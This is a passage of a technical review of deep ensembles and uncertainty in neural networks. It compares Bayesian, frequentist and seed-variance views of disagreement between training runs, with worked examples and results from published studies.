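With ten classes and a reference that is 90% accurate, a network that is 80% accurate would differ from the reference on 28% of images in the first case and 11% in the second. If both are 90% accurate, the figures are 19% and zero. The variants gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. Independent runs combined diversity and accuracy better, though they stayed below the upper limit. Their advantage grew on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

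The difference was also large for unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs that fit none of the ten classes. For five networks from each method, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each network's probabilities and the group's average. By their formula, this sum is five times the mutual information described in the previous section. It was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for checkpoints from one run, 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the Gaussian with correlations and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian. An approximate Bayesian network that resembles the diagonal Gaussian would thus give an estimate of epistemic uncertainty less than a tenth of an ensemble's. However, the experiment has no reference value for the correct amount.

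Fort and colleagues, like others before them, found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stayed low, although it rises in the middle of a straight line between them. The predictions changed along such a path while accuracy stayed nearly the same. A continuous range of functions therefore fits the training data almost equally well, as the Bayesian argument assumes.

### How often training finds each solution

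The posterior also determines how much each function should count, but gradient descent does not sample functions in those proportions. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that the probability of an ensemble member ending at a given minimum equals the probability that its initial weights lie in that minimum's basin. The result assumes that the loss has separate local minima and that training follows the gradient in very small steps for long enough. A mediocre solution with a large basin will therefore appear more often than a good one with a small basin.

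In the medical example, suppose the initial weights fall equally often into the basins of the three explanations. The ensemble's average then tends towards 53% instead of 65%, and its variance towards 0.109 instead of 0.093. Training more members brings the estimates closer to these wrong figures. The theorem is a simplification, because the solutions of a large network usually form continuous sets, but Wild and colleagues explain that the ensemble still depends on the starting distribution. They conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

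Wilson and Izmailov partly anticipated this objection. They point out that an integral can be estimated from points in the regions that contribute most to it, without random samples from the posterior. That is true of numerical integration in general, but such methods usually weight each point to correct for where it lies, whereas a deep ensemble weights all its points equally.

One could weight the members by how well they fit the training data, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) does in its Bayesian version of an ensemble, where each member's weight is proportional to the probability it assigns to that data. For large networks, a member whose total log-probability is 5 lower than another's, a tiny difference over 50,000 examples, would get less than 1% of the other's weight, so the ensemble could shrink to one effective member.

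Shaker and Hüllermeier also consider a weaker reading, in which the members are a set of candidates without exact probabilities. They let each member's prior weight vary within fixed limits and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the resulting predictions can vary. They compared the two readings by withholding the most uncertain predictions and checking the accuracy of the rest. The readings did equally well on total uncertainty, and one of the set-based measures seemed better on epistemic uncertainty. The ensembles were random forests of ten decision trees, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. Still, the weaker reading avoids the problem of proportions, because it doesn't treat the frequency of a solution as its probability.

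Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the stronger reading by changing the prior. In empirical Bayes, the statistician chooses the prior that makes the observed data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their probability on settings of the weights that fit the data as well as possible. Suppose that every member of an ensemble reaches this best fit, and that the prior gives each member an equal share. Then every member gives the data the same probability c, and

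posterior ∝ prior × c ∝ prior

so the posterior is identical to the prior, and averaging the members is exact Bayesian averaging. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no conflict with the theorem of Wild and colleagues, which concerns a prior fixed in advance.

The proof is correct, but very little about disagreement between ensemble members follows from it. It applies equally well to an ensemble of one, since a prior that puts all its probability on a single best-fitting network is also optimal. The resulting posterior has no epistemic uncertainty. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal in their sense, that their result doesn't identify which of them gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong.

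### Comparisons with sampled posteriors

An ensemble might still come close to the posterior in practice. Testing this requires a reliable sample from the posterior, and the standard way to get one is *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable settings are lower. It accepts or rejects each new position by a rule that makes the number of samples in each region proportional to its posterior probability in the long run. A continuous series of samples is called a *chain*.

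Wilson and Izmailov made such a comparison on a small problem with one input and several clusters of data points, using 200 combined chains as the reference. Between the clusters, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as the reference, while a single-basin Bayesian approximation was far too confident. Adding members brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but drawing more samples from the single basin hardly helped.

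In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) extended the test to a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. They used 512 specialised processors to run three chains of 240 samples each, which took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. The table compares methods that need less computation with this reference. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, so a lower figure means a closer match.

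| Method | Same top class as reference | Total variation | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Variational network | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

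Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient descent and takes little compute, and the variational network is a Bayesian approximation that gives each weight an independent bell curve. The ensemble came closer to the reference than the variational network did, and about as close as Langevin sampling. This makes it hard to justify calling the other two methods Bayesian but not the ensemble. But the ensemble was clearly further from the reference than one of the reference's chains was from the others, and its predictions were more confident than the reference's.

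All these figures are for averaged predictions, which can be the same whether or not the members agree. So a match in the average doesn't show that disagreement between members equals the posterior's epistemic uncertainty.

The posterior also doesn't always perform better than an ensemble. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar defects, the reference posterior was right 70.9% of the time and the ensemble 77.0%. The reference posterior was better at telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, scoring 0.881 against the ensemble's 0.853, where guessing scores 0.5. A posterior is only as good as its prior and model, so an ensemble can be useful on unfamiliar data for reasons unrelated to how closely it resembles a posterior.

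The study also changes Fort and colleagues' account of separate solutions. If the posterior consisted of isolated basins, each chain would stay in one of them, and several chains together would give much more varied predictions than one. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance across all chains with the variance within each. Their measure was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews, where 1 means that a single chain's predictions are as varied as those of several. The chains did differ in some of their weights. A long chain can apparently travel through connected regions that contain very different functions, which fits the low-loss paths of 2019. It remains true, as Fort and colleagues found, that independent runs give different functions and that simple approximations around one solution miss much of the variety. Training from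 new initial weights finds that variety with relatively little computation, but a long chain may find it too.

Recent comparisons disagree about how much careful sampling adds. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that plain ensembles, once large enough, match or beat ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks on data that resemble the training data. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports the opposite for two small datasets, using Bayesian ensembles that draw many samples for each member. On ionosphere radar data, a Bayesian ensemble with one member had an average log-probability of −0.154 for the test outcomes (higher is better), against −0.292 for a plain ensemble of 8,000 networks that used nearly 1,000 times as much computation. Averaging 8,000 runs removes almost all the variation between runs,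 so more initial weights could not have closed the gap. The plain ensemble was also less accurate, at 91.5% against 94.4%, so its lower log-probability is not purely a result of worse uncertainty estimates.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), a study of networks that learn from many datasets how to make predictions on a new one, still follows Fort and colleagues in treating ensemble members as draws from distinct modes. Its ensembles improved on their average member by 1.7–3.1% in log-probability within the range of dataset sizes used in training and by 1.8–2.7% beyond it. A variational method that samples around one solution gained 0.2–2.5% within the range and nothing beyond it. These gains agree with the 2019 results. However, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to forecasts of the El Niño climate pattern, notes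 that for the usual losses, an averaged prediction never has a higher loss than its members have on average. Because this holds whatever caused the members to differ, the gains are weak evidence for the Bayesian reading.

### Keeping members apart away from the data

Ordinary training does not reward ensemble members for disagreeing where there are no data. Their predictions there depend on the network's design, the initial weights and the path of training. If these lead all the members to extrapolate from the training data in the same way, they will agree even without evidence.

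D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes members apart. At each step, member i moves in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ|data) − [Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ)] / [Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

where the gradients are with respect to wᵢ, and k is a measure of similarity that is largest when two members are identical. The first term pulls the member towards a good fit, and the second pushes it away from members that resemble it. With more and more members, D'Angelo and Fortuin show, the ensemble approaches the true posterior. The force thus addresses the problem of proportions as well as the lack of diversity.

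Another version of the method compares the members' predictions instead of their weights. On a small problem with two clusters of data points, ordinary ensembles and those with repulsion between weights showed too little uncertainty in the gap, while ensembles with repulsion between predictions came close to the result of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In a similar experiment by Wilson and Izmailov, however, the ordinary ensemble did well between clusters. Whether runs disagree in a gap evidently depends on details of the network and its training, which is a serious weakness in using their disagreement to measure ignorance.

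The benefits were less clear for photographs. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the networks could recognise SVHN images as unfamiliar. With one version of repulsion between predictions, the score based on disagreement rose from 0.736 to 0.758, but the score based on the entropy of the average prediction fell from 0.843 to 0.791, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.9%. On pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, the same version slightly improved all three measures. The method compares predictions on batches of training inputs, so it influences predictions on unfamiliar images only indirectly.

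Wild and colleagues developed ensembles with noise and repulsion, and proved that these approach a well-defined optimum. On eight regression datasets, neither version consistently beat plain ensembles. They explain this with an artificial loss that has 2,000 local minima. Of 20 ensemble members, 16 were alone in their minimum, and noise or repulsion hardly moved them. A practical ensemble has so few members and so many possible solutions that members seldom end up in the same one, so a force that separates them has little effect. For the same reason, five or ten networks are too few to represent the proportions of the posterior by any method.

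Researchers continue to use repulsion. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists versions that push ensemble members apart in their weights, internal features, sensitivity to the input or predictions. In astronomy, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses repulsion to keep the members of an accurate ensemble from clustering around one solution.

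*Randomised prior functions* produce disagreement more directly. Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks, one that is trained and one that keeps its random initial weights. Where there are data, training makes the first network compensate for the second, so the sums agree. Far from the data, training does not enforce this compensation, and the members differ because their fixed networks differ. For very wide networks, this kind of construction can make the spread between members equal a posterior variance. The random weights then act as an explicit prior, and the amount of disagreement far from the data depends on the scale the designer chose for the fixed networks.

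## The view that initial weights add noise from the training procedure

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how it would perform if someone repeated the whole study with a new randomly drawn training set and a new random seed, while the truth stayed fixed. A Bayesian may read two runs that disagree as two explanations that the data allow, but a frequentist can read them as one method giving slightly random answers. On this view, random initial weights add error to each prediction, but the size of that error doesn't necessarily show how well the training data represent the world.

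### The error of one network in three parts

Huang and colleagues divide the error of a trained network by comparing four predictions of a numerical outcome at the same input x:

- b(x) is the best possible prediction. For squared error, this is the true mean outcome.
- h∞(x) is the average prediction over all possible initial weights, given unlimited training data.
- h̄(x) is the same average, given only the actual training set.
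- h(x) is the prediction of one trained network.

The three parts of epistemic uncertainty are the gaps between neighbours in this list:

approximation error = h∞ − b

data variability = h̄ − h∞

procedural variability = h − h̄

They add up to h − b, the full error of the network's prediction. The aleatoric part is y − b, the distance from the best prediction to the actual outcome.

Suppose the true mean blood pressure of a group of patients is 130. One network predicts 132, the average prediction over initial weights is 134, and with unlimited data that average would be 131. The approximation error is +1 (131 − 130), the data variability is +3 (134 − 131) and the procedural variability is −2 (132 − 134), for a total error of +2. This network's initial weights happened to cancel part of the error from the data, so averaging many runs would make the prediction worse. Over many choices of initial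 weights, however, procedural variability raises the average squared error.

In this scheme, data variability covers slightly more than the luck of the draw. Networks trained on 100 examples may all be too smooth, for instance because a penalty keeps their weights small. That shared error belongs to h̄ − h∞, because unlimited data would remove it, but comparing several training sets of 100 examples would not reveal it. Only the part that varies from one training set to the next contributes to the variance of the predictions:

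variance of h = variance of h̄ across training sets + average variance of h across seeds, with the data fixed

This is the law of total variance again. A deep ensemble gives only the second term. Estimating the first takes far more work because it requires many training sets and many runs on each, as Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) point out in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*.

That earlier draft measured procedural variability from the single best-fitting network instead of the average, and it assumed that the procedural and data parts were uncorrelated. Huang and colleagues later dropped this assumption because they considered it too restrictive. They wanted to help people decide where to focus their effort, and they advise working on the training if the procedural part is larger and collecting more data if the data part is larger.

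### How the initial function survives training

A network makes predictions even before training, so its random initial weights define a function s(x). For very wide networks, Huang and colleagues give an exact formula for how training changes this function. The formula uses the *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′), which measures how strongly a training step on the input x′ changes the prediction at x. The kernel is the dot product of the prediction's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′. In an ordinary network, it depends on the initial weights and changes during training. As the layers grow wider, each weight needs to move less, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant during training and is the same for every run.

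The formula assumes that training minimises squared error, uses all the examples at every step, takes very small steps and continues until nothing changes. The order of the data then has no effect, which leaves the initial weights as the only source of procedural variability. The trained network is

h(x) = s(x) + K(x,X) [K(X,X) + λnI]⁻¹ (y − s(X))

Here X and y are the training inputs and outcomes, n is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving the weights from their initial values. The last bracket contains the errors of the initial function on the training data. Training fits a smooth correction to these errors and adds it to s.

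With one training example and no penalty, the formula follows from a short argument. Scale the kernel so that K(x₁,x₁) = 1, and write k for K(x,x₁). Each training step that changes the prediction at x₁ by some amount changes the prediction at x by k times that amount. Training stops when the prediction at x₁ has moved from s(x₁) to y₁, so

h(x) = s(x) + k(y₁ − s(x₁))

Let y₁ be 2 and k be 0.8. In one run, the initial function is 0.5 at x₁ and −0.3 at x, so the trained network predicts −0.3 + 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9 at x. In another run, the initial function is −0.4 at x₁ and 0.1 at x, so the prediction at x is 0.1 + 0.8 × (2 + 0.4) = 2.02. Both trained networks predict exactly 2 at x₁. At a distant input where k is zero, both keep their initial values.

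Rearranging the formula separates what the runs share from what they do not:

h(x) = k·y₁ + [s(x) − k·s(x₁)]

The bracket is what remains of the initial function. If s has mean zero and covariance K, the variance of the bracket is 1 + k² − 2k² = 1 − k². This variance is 0 at the training input, 0.36 at k = 0.8 and 1 far away. Disagreement therefore rises with distance from the data, as a measure of ignorance should.

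However, y₁ does not appear in the bracket. The disagreement depends on where the training inputs lie and not at all on the outcomes, so a careful measurement and a sloppy one produce the same amount. Noise in y₁ affects only the term k·y₁, which is identical in every run. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, repeating the measurement at x₁ would change the averaged prediction with a variance of 0.25k². The two kinds of variation have opposite patterns:

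| Input | k | Variance over initial weights | Variance over noise in y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training input | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A nearby input | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A distant input | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the training input, all runs agree perfectly on a value that rests on a single noisy measurement.

The formula also qualifies the statement by Huang and colleagues that procedural variability is present even with infinite data. Suppose someone measures the outcome at x₁ many times and trains with a penalty λ. The trained prediction at x₁ is then a weighted average of the mean measurement and the initial value s(x₁), with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the initial value. With λ = 0.1, this weight stays at about 9% however many measurements there are. If the penalty shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, the weight does too. In this idealised case, unlimited data can therefore remove procedural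 variability wherever there are data. The formula does not establish this for networks of ordinary width, which can settle into different solutions.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, use the variance from this theory as the epistemic uncertainty that an infinite ensemble captures. They work on reinforcement learning, where a network learns to predict the long-term reward of each action. They train a single network, rather than an ensemble, to reproduce a second network whose random weights stay fixed. The training uses the recorded situations and actions but replaces the real rewards with artificial ones computed from the fixed network. For very wide networks, they prove that the copy's squared error equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble trained on the real rewards. In tests on simulated grid worlds, where agents had to reject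 tasks they could not perform, this single model did about as well as large ensembles. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore be a useful guide to which situations the data cover, even though it carries no information about the rewards received in them.

### When the spread equals a Bayesian posterior

The expression 1 − k² also appears in a standard result in Bayesian statistics. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, and a kernel gives their covariance. If the prior variance is 1 everywhere, one exact measurement at x₁ reduces the variance at x to 1 − k². So if the initial function has covariance K, each training run yields a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, and the spread between runs equals the posterior's spread.

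The spread of a wide ensemble is that of a posterior only if the tangent kernel is a multiple of the covariance of the initial function. Standard networks do not meet this condition because, as He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, the tangent kernel adds up contributions from the weights of every layer, while the covariance of the initial function equals the contribution of the last layer alone.

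The one-point example shows the effect if k stays at 0.8 but the initial function has a variance of 0.5 at both inputs and a covariance of 0.35 between them. The ensemble's variance after training is then 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.26. This matches neither the 0.36 of the posterior based on K nor the 0.255 of a Gaussian process that starts from the initial function's own covariance.

He and colleagues correct this by adding a fixed random function to each network. They draw a second set of random weights, set those in the last layer to zero, and calculate how fast the network's output would change if the initial weights moved in the direction given by this second set. The resulting function has exactly the missing covariance. It stays fixed during training, much like the fixed networks in the randomised priors of the previous section. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member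 is then an exact draw from the posterior with K as its prior covariance. An infinite ensemble of these members has the same average prediction as a standard one, and its spread is never smaller.

When the training outcomes are noisy, the method also adds separate random noise to each member's outcomes and uses a penalty to hold its weights near their initial values. With the noise variance of 0.25 from the table, the posterior variance is 1 − k²/1.25, or 0.20 at the training input, 0.49 at the nearby input and 1 at the distant one. Adding the two columns of the table gives 0.25, 0.52 and 1. The first two sums are slightly higher because the networks in the table fit the noisy measurement exactly, whereas the posterior gives it less weight. The posterior includes both the effect of noise in the training data and the spread of possible functions, while an ordinary ensemble trained to fit its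 data exactly samples only the spread of functions.

The experiments suggest that this matters in some settings. On a curve with 20 training points in two clusters, the modified ensemble matched the exact posterior, while a standard ensemble was overconfident away from the points. He and colleagues also trained networks on the first 700,000 records in a dataset of 2008 flights and used them to predict delays on later flights. The modified ensembles did slightly worse on the flights immediately afterwards and better on flights much later in the year, when conditions had changed.

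In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were also tested on letters, and any answer to a letter counted as wrong. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles' error was more than 15% lower than that of the alternatives, but they made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. With a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on both photographs and house numbers, the modified ensemble's confidence predicted errors no better than a standard ensemble's. The theory describes networks whose kernel stays constant during training, and He and colleagues did not work out corrections for networks of finite width.

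### What the ensemble's epistemic term leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, and deep ensembles are their main example. As an ensemble gains members, the variance of their predicted means approaches

average over γ of (f_γ(x) − f̄(x))²

where f_γ is the mean predicted by the network with seed γ, and f̄ is the average of these means over all seeds. This is the standard epistemic estimate for numerical outcomes, and no other training set appears in it. It equals the procedural variability for the one training set in use. It omits the movement of f̄ from one training set to another, and it also omits the distance between f̄ and the truth.

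Jiménez and colleagues measured the missing parts on an artificial problem with a known answer. The true curve oscillates rapidly for x below 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy for larger x. They drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks with different seeds on each, 200 in all. They repeated this with training sets of 50, 100 and 500 examples. The variation among seeds within a training set gives the procedural part, and the variation among the 20 training-set averages gives the data part.

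The procedural part was larger at nearly all inputs. Both parts shrank as the training sets grew, as Jiménez and colleagues had expected, because the starting point matters less when more data constrain the result. If the procedural part were pure noise from the training procedure, there would be no particular reason to expect it to change with the amount of data.

The variance estimated by a deep ensemble of 10 networks was much closer to the procedural part than to the total. It averaged 0.007 with 100 examples and 0.004 with 500, while the total across training sets and seeds was 0.041 and 0.013, respectively. The ensemble leaves out variability from the training data, but this can hardly explain the whole gap, since the procedural part was usually more than half of the total. The ensemble therefore seems to have underestimated even the procedural part, which it is meant to capture, perhaps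 because its networks did not always train for as long as those used for the comparison.

The same researchers ran a similar test on 1.2 million taxi trips in New York, using networks that predicted the logarithm of the trip's duration. They could not draw new data, so they divided the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The total variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The estimate from a deep ensemble was 0.0083, this time close to the procedural part. The data part may be even smaller than these figures imply, because an average over only five seeds still contains a fifth of the procedural variance, about 0.002. That remainder counts as data variability unless the calculation corrects for it.

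Training each member on a random resample of the data did not fill the gap in these tests. The resampled ensembles gave values of 0.006 on the artificial problem with 100 examples and 0.0082 on the taxi data, almost the same as those from ordinary ensembles.

The more serious omission is bias. In the oscillating region, every network smoothed over the curve in roughly the same way. Because the networks agreed, the epistemic estimate was low. Their shared error then reappeared in the aleatoric estimate, which on average absorbs any error in the predicted mean:

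predicted variance = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the network outputs a noise variance of 0.26. A user would conclude that the outcome is inherently unpredictable there and that more data would not help. But almost all of that variance is error that a better model could remove.

With 100 examples, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147. Its square, 0.022, is three times the ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance. With 500 examples, the bias was still 0.100. Jiménez and colleagues found no correlation between bias and the epistemic estimates across the methods they compared, so a low estimate was no assurance of low bias.

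On the taxi data, the distortion was also larger where the networks were more biased, but it hardly affected the average noise estimate. An ensemble trained on 1% of the trips estimated an average noise variance of 0.1222, which differed by 0.0004 from the estimate of networks trained on all the trips. This comparison is weaker than the one on artificial data because the true noise is unknown and both sets of networks may share the same bias.

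Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for deep ensembles, but their results show that it does not hold for every method. With 100 examples, their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler gave an epistemic variance of 2.1, about 50 times the total they had measured. They attribute this to the sampler's failure to learn the curve.

### Whether the name "epistemic" fits

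Researchers who separate the procedural part from the data part still usually call both epistemic. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that a correct estimate should consist mostly of the procedural part. They show how to estimate mutual information with the *bootstrap*, a frequentist technique that imitates new training sets by randomly weighting the existing examples and refitting the model each time. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the mutual information among the refitted models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

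To separate the uncertainty due to random seeds from the uncertainty due to reweighting the training data, researchers trained 25 networks with different seeds on each of 25 reweighted training sets, or 10 on each of 10 for ImageNet. The part due to reweighting was only 11% as large as the part due to seeds on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a collection of news articles and 66% on 900 photographs of skin lesions. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, the figure was still only 21%. Ordinary resampling, which leaves out some examples, raised it from 11% to 24% on the full CIFAR-10 data. The estimate from a standard deep ensemble was 84% to 98% as large as the part due to seeds and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order.

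These measurements are useful, but the theorem does not justify calling the seed part epistemic. The theorem assumes that there is a single best setting of the weights and that fitting the model finds it. If so, every seed would lead to the same network and the seed part would be zero, so a large seed part is a sign that the theorem does not apply. Jain and Bates acknowledge that this assumption looks tenuous for deep networks.

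A better argument for calling procedural variability epistemic is that it fits the definition. It is part of the gap between a network's prediction and the true mean, and better training can reduce it. It cannot be aleatoric, because it has nothing to do with noise in a new outcome. It also shrank with more data in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, and in very wide networks it grows with distance from the training inputs, as epistemic uncertainty should.

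The argument against is that reducibility is too weak a test. If a clinic's software added a random number to every blood pressure it predicted, the predictions would be less accurate, and averaging repeated outputs would remove the problem. But the size of the random numbers would be unrelated to how well anyone understands the patients. A network's initial function affects its predictions in a similar way, and the designer chooses its scale. In the one-point example, doubling s raises the variance from 1 to 4 far from the data. Subtracting s from the network's output throughout training makes every run start at zero and end at k·y₁, so the runs agree everywhere, including where there are no data. The training example, the kernel and everyone's knowledge of the truth are the same in all three cases.

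Computation alone can remove procedural variability, but that does not settle whether the variability is epistemic uncertainty. Someone who is unsure of the thousandth digit of π is ignorant of a fact, and can learn it by calculation without any new data. Averaging many runs is different because it gives the training method's average prediction, which may be far from the true mean that the user wants to know. In the one-point example, the average prediction at a distant input is zero, whatever the true mean is there.

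For a single network, procedural variability is part of the expected error, and calling it epistemic is consistent with the definition. An ensemble's average contains little of this variability, so disagreement among the members can only be an indirect sign of the average's remaining errors. Jain and Bates suggest that where the seed part dominates, training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A bigger ensemble can make the average more accurate, but its members disagree just as much as before, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on their disagreement would not show the improvement.

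The one-point example shows when the indirect sign is reliable. Suppose the true function t is drawn at random in the same way as the initial functions, and y₁ is its exact value at x₁. The average prediction at x is k·t(x₁), so its error is t(x) − k·t(x₁). This has the same form as the remnant of the initial function, s(x) − k·s(x₁), so it has the same variance, 1 − k². Disagreement between runs then equals the expected squared error of their average. The equality depends on the truth resembling an untrained network. If the truth varies more sharply than the initial functions do, like the oscillating curve in the simulation, the runs can agree closely on a wrong prediction.

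## The view that disagreement between runs adds little information

Whether disagreement between networks counts as epistemic uncertainty matters less if the disagreement has little practical use. Two claims suggest that it has little. The first is that the seed hardly affects a network's overall performance, so a user loses little by training only once. The second is that disagreement between networks adds little information beyond a single network's own probabilities. Each claim needs its own evidence, because two equally accurate networks can still give different answers to many inputs.

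### Lucky seeds and test scores

Some seeds appear to be better than others. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.0% but ranged from 89.0% to 90.8%, a gap that computer vision researchers would generally consider significant. In 500 longer runs, the spread did not narrow after accuracy levelled off. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better and suspected that many published results are overstated because of them.

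In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested this idea on a larger scale, with 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. One of those lengths was zero epochs, or zero passes through the training data, so those networks were untrained.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
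|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. To find out whether these runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the single best run did not beat it at all. But after short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

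Chance alone can produce such a spread. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and suppose that a run's error on one image makes its errors on other images neither more nor less likely. The variance of the error rate on n images is then

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For example, suppose every run classifies the same 9,000 images correctly and has an independent 50% chance of an error on each of the other 1,000. The average accuracy is 95%, and the variance is 1,000 × 0.25 / 10,000² = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. These runs are equally good by construction, but their scores vary about as much as those of Jordan's fully trained networks.

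For the real networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and the observed figure was 0.149. Jordan proves that the difference between the observed and predicted variances, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. The resulting standard deviation is 0.033 points, so the variance is about a twentieth of that on the test set. A thousand networks trained on ImageNet gave a similar figure, 0.034. Because Picard ranked seeds by their scores on a single set of images, much of that ranking may have been luck.

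Other kinds of training leave larger differences between runs. Jordan estimated a real standard deviation of 0.52 points for networks trained for only four epochs on CIFAR-10. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an already trained language model, to recognise paraphrases, with 1,000 runs for each size. The estimate was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose training was unstable.

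Results for newer language models are also mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs at several model sizes and found performance largely stable, apart from some unstable runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of five models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.008, which changes the probability a model typically gives to the correct next fragment of text by less than 1%. Three models with 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on average over many tasks. On one grammar test, however, the method under study seemed to raise the score by 0.9 points or lower it by 0.3, depending on the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, although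 their ability to predict ordinary text was relatively stable.

Fine-tuning again produced larger differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds per task and found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.3 points on a test about duplicate questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Independent errors cannot explain a spread that large, because for a given average error rate, Jordan's formula gives at most the usual error bar, which it reaches when all questions are equally hard. The larger spread means that a run's errors on different questions tend to occur together, so some of the fine-tuned models were probably better than others.

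### Equal accuracy with different answers

Networks trained with different seeds can have nearly the same average accuracy and still give different answers to many individual inputs. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified one particular photograph correctly. After 128 epochs, two networks with different seeds gave different answers for about 5% of the test images, close to the 5.6% average error rate after 64 epochs.

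Networks that give the same answers can still differ in the scores behind them. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, take the gap between a network's two logits in two-class problems and compare its distribution over the test set with the average distribution from many runs. Their measure is roughly the share of test inputs that one must discount before a statistical test can no longer tell the two distributions apart. In their experiments, it was more informative than accuracy alone. However, it compares whole distributions rather than outputs for the same input, so two networks could be confident about entirely different inputs and still appear similar by this measure.

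These differences matter most to people whose treatment or loan depends on a prediction. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures it by ambiguity, the share of test cases on which comparable models do not all agree. This share grows with the number of models. In the example with 1,000 uncertain images, two runs differ on about 500 of them, but ten runs all agree on almost none. Models may also use different features to reach the same decision, which a count of conflicting answers would not show.

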